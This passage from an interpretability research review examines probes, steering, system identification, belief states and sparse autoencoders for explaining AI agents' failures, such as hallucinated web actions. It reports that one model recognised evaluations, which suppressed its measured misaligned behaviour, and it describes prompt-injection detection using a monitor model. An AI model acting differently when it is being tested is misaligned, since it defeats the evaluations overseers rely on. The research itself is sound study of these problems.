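Aghzal and colleagues' evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, working on live websites. Each prompt listed the actions that the page allowed, and an action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. The agent took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes and hallucinated 32.6% of them. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options.

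The search for responsible components mostly failed. Disturbing single components in valid steps produced invalid actions, but these were garbled strings. The agent's usual hallucinations were plausible labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The best of several dozen joint interventions tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It repaired 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions. If these rates held for every action, the hallucination rate would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

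Probes did much better. One that read the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.80. The researchers then pushed the residual stream along another probe's direction at the point where the agent starts to specify a page element. This repaired 85.4% of hallucinations and broke 7.0% of valid actions, which would bring the overall hallucination rate down to about 9.5%. The steering itself would have caused half of the remaining hallucinations. The 85.4% matches 35 of 41 cases and was the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so it is probably a little optimistic.

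Changing the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list cut the repair rate to 58.1% (18 of 31 cases), a drop that is probably too large to be due to chance. The direction therefore depends partly on how the prompt presents the actions.

These results suggest that many components contribute to the decision, but through only a few directions. Many heads and blocks could each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream. Scaling a few of them would then have little effect, while a push along that direction could reverse the decision. This is encouraging for system identification, which depends on finding a few directions that matter but not on identifying the components that write to them.

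The patching results are less informative than they seem. The list of actions matters, because blurring it lowered the probability that the agent would write "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.68 when the researchers blurred the task description or the start of the element's specification. Restoring one vector in the last layer then raised the probability by 0.36. But the model seems to predict the word from this vector, in which case restoring it would bring back the original answer whatever the cause. Consistent with this, the blurred probability plus the recovery is about 0.69 for all three parts of the prompt.

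The early probe result may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt included up to three previous steps, each with a verdict, so the probe may have partly detected that the agent had just failed. Some pages may also cause more hallucinations than others. A predictor based only on the prompt would show how much of the 0.80 comes from this information.

Aghzal and colleagues treat the early signal as evidence that commitment may have built up over earlier turns, but they measured it within single turns. The case shows that a small set of components doesn't explain this failure, but not how the failure develops over an episode. Their November 2026 paper keeps the headline figures of the earlier position paper but discusses only localizability and stationarity, leaving out the closed system. It concludes that current tools can detect a bad decision before the agent acts and steer the agent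 away from it, but can't explain how the agent reached it.

### Whether system identification avoids these problems

A fitted model can represent a cause without locating it in particular components. Harrasse and colleagues, for instance, describe a "latent reasoning policy" without assuming it sits in any one part of the network. If five tool results each make an agent slightly more committed to a plan, a fitted model can add up their effects over the five turns.

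System identification, however, assumes that a few variables are enough to describe an agent's dynamics. This assumption could fail for the web agent. A model with ten variables might predict that the agent is about to look for a search box, but unless the input summary includes whether the page has one, the model can't distinguish a valid action from a hallucinated one.

Patching needs two comparable runs, whereas system identification can learn from runs that all differ. It requires stationarity, meaning that the same rule holds throughout, unless the analyst can identify the regimes in which different rules apply. A changing context is therefore not an obstacle in itself.

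Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that, in two language models, the number of dimensions the activity occupies grows steadily with position in the text. The correlation between a token's vector and earlier ones also depends on position. A rule fitted to early turns may therefore fail in later ones. Models that switch between regimes may not help, because they need regimes that recur, and a steadily growing number of dimensions does not return to earlier values. Fitting a dynamics model to turns 1 to 20 and testing it on turns 21 to 40 would show how serious the problem is.

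Patching can also work better on agents than the argument implies. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matched pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen at its first step. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases, and they count this low rate as a failure of the method. But each case where it did hallucinate gives a pair of prompts that differ only in the deleted action. If about two-thirds of the 300 first steps were valid, there would be around 75 such pairs, enough for a patching study of the first step. Matched pairs are harder to get at later steps. At the second step, the two runs chose the same element in 28% of pairs, and about half of all the words on their two pages appeared on both. Restarting an episode from a later turn with one altered tool result would create new pairs at these steps.

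System identification has its clearest advantage in the closed system, because its equation includes the input u(t). This advantage is limited, though. If an agent clicks "Pay" and the bank either accepts or refuses the card, a fitted model can describe how the agent's state responds to either answer, but it can't predict which answer will come. Forecasting failures several turns ahead without recorded tool results would also require a model of the environment. Researchers can also use mechanistic tools to trace the influence of tool results, since these enter the context as ordinary tokens.

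### Judging methods by what they can do

Aghzal and colleagues consider the objection that existing causal tools will scale to agents if researchers apply them more carefully. They agree that the tools give partial insights, but expect attribution to single components to become intractable as the number of possible causes grows. Their own experiments don't rule out the objection, because rescaling whole heads and blocks is an imprecise test. Changing only each component's output along the probe's direction might have repaired many more cases.

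Another reply is that a full explanation may be the wrong goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, no longer has reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim. The team had found progress disappointing, and says that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning. It now judges a method by how well it performs on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the problem researchers ultimately want to solve. It also starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and tries more complex ones only when those fail.

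The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because it could tell when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, in which the field had invested far more work, did no better. The team also reports that probes built on sparse autoencoder features mostly failed to generalise better to new kinds of data, though it still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

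This standard is hard for system identification to meet because the method is complex and has simple alternatives. A suitable proxy task might be choosing which tool result to change so that an agent abandons a bad plan. The alternatives would include a language model that reads the transcript and a steering direction derived from one pair of prompts. The pruning method of Harrasse and colleagues has already outperformed majority voting, a simple alternative, on reasoning problems. REVEAL's gains on agent tasks are not the same kind of evidence for system identification, because REVEAL steers without a fitted rule.

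Understanding still matters under the pragmatic standard. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, so an equation that correctly predicted the size and duration of a push would meet it.

### Belief states

In one line of work, theory supplies the state and the rule in advance, and researchers look for them inside a transformer. The text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. A reader who knows the process but can't see its state can keep a list of probabilities for the possible states, called a belief. If the belief is the row vector η and the next token is w, the new belief is

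η′ = η T(w) / (η T(w) 1)

Each entry of the matrix T(w) is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting w. The vector 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, one process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. A reader who starts in the middle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The reader therefore expects a random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit, and the reader knows the position exactly.

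In system identification terms, the belief is the state, the token is the input, and the formula is the governing equation. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text from such processes. For one process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream reproduced the fractal, and the pattern collapsed when the researchers matched the activity to the wrong beliefs.

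A second process had 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token but different later ones. The transformer represented these states differently, and distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so recording the last layer alone would have missed part of the state.

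Finding the right state doesn't show that the network updates it by the formula. In the three-state example, the belief was readable from the last layer's output, which the network doesn't use when processing later tokens. Editing the belief there could change the next-token prediction, but the network would still compute the following belief from the text, so the edit wouldn't affect it. The equation would describe successive vectors very well but wrongly predict the effect of this edit.

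Real text may contain many hidden variables at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that beliefs about independent factors can fit into separate, orthogonal subspaces. Five factors with three states each have 243 joint states, so a general belief about them needs 242 numbers, but ten are enough if the factors are independent. An agent's state might be similarly compact if its beliefs about the task, the tools and the user were independent, but they often won't be, since a failed tool call can change all three.

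*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. One model wrote the text while an experimenter steered it along one of eight feature directions at each token. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could change to any of the others, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the active direction, and only the 0.08 difference reflects knowledge of the transitions. Similarly, finding a readable variable in an agent would be weak evidence that the agent had learned how the variable changes.

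In a model trained on ordinary text, the evidence is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features with belief-like geometry. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test that required the group to predict the next token better than its best single feature. Only one of those five also had a high steering score, and it seemed to concern grammatical person (I, you or they), which is very different from an agent's plan.

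*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tested whether a readable variable of this kind has any effect. The test documents switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. In ten models, linear decoders could read how long ago each change had happened. Pushing the activity towards a different value changed the decoder's output to that value 94% of the time. This did not show that the model's predictions had changed too. Pushing the encoded time since the last language switch had no consistent effect on which language the model predicted next, even though that prediction did depend on the schedule. Editing one vector in one layer may not be enough, because later tokens can still attend to the earlier sentences and recompute the time.

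### Sparse features with memory

Ordinary sparse autoencoders handle each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that the autoencoders' training objective amounts to assuming that features are independent across tokens, which is wrong for text that stays on a topic. Their alternative splits each vector into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) instead reserve a fifth of the features for slow, high-level content and train them to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. The resulting features were smoother and followed changes of subject, but smoothness was part of the training objective, so it is weak evidence about the model's own dynamics.

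Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to a fitted rule whose variables are interpretable features. Each feature j has a state

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

where a_j is the feature's activation at the current token and training chooses λ_j. This is a linear model with a diagonal matrix, so every feature has its own eigenvalue. At the maximum λ of 0.999, the state takes about 690 tokens to halve. Most features turned out to be fast. A probe that read only the slowest features could tell the subject of the text nearly as well as one that read features the researchers had selected using subject labels.

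Luo and colleagues also applied the method to records of agents that had read either harmless text or a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or email. They replayed the records through Gemma-2-2B, which acted as a monitor. Fast features detected the injection best at the moment it appeared, while slow features retained the signal better over the next 350 tokens. Pushing the monitor's activity along the slow features made it more likely to report an injection.

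The equation smooths the record rather than forecasting it, because a_j(t) comes from the same vector that the method reconstructs. It also has the omitted-input problem. A feature can have a high λ because the text keeps returning to the same subject, even if the model carries no information forward. In the same study, features in ordinary autoencoders persisted for less time when successive sentences came from different documents, so continuity in the text accounts for some of the persistence.

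An agent's plan may also outlast any of these features. A state with λ = 0.999 loses more than 99% of its value after 5,000 tokens, which might be only a few turns, unless something reactivates it. Because the matrix is diagonal, the model can't represent one feature influencing another, such as surprise reducing commitment. Luo and colleagues made only an initial attempt to add such influences, and they make no causal claim about the agents whose records they replayed.

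### Predicting the effect of steering

Fitted dynamics have predicted the effects of interventions on an interpretable direction, though over layers rather than turns. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) starts from directions for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. For each prompt, it builds a linear model with 32 variables, one of which is the position along the concept direction. This model predicts how much a small push at each layer will change the final reading of the concept. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured effects ranked the layers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99. The linear model also showed how to divide a push among the layers. The best alternative, an equal push at every layer, often needed two to five times as much energy for the same effect.

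Part of this success follows from the method. The researchers calculated the linear model from the network's responses to small changes, so it has to predict responses to other small changes well. The more important finding is that 32 variables were enough, when the residual stream has 1,280. The average correlations in the two smaller GPT-2 models were 0.77 and 0.81, so the approximation improved with size, at least within this one old family.

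They also held the earlier tokens fixed, so their model, like the Jacobians of Fernando and Guitchounts, leaves out the influence of one token on later ones. To do the same for turns, researchers would have to perturb a feature at the end of one turn, let the agent write its output and receive a tool result, and measure the feature again in the next turn. They would have to average the results over many restarts. Patching could then identify which attention heads carried the effect from one turn to the next.
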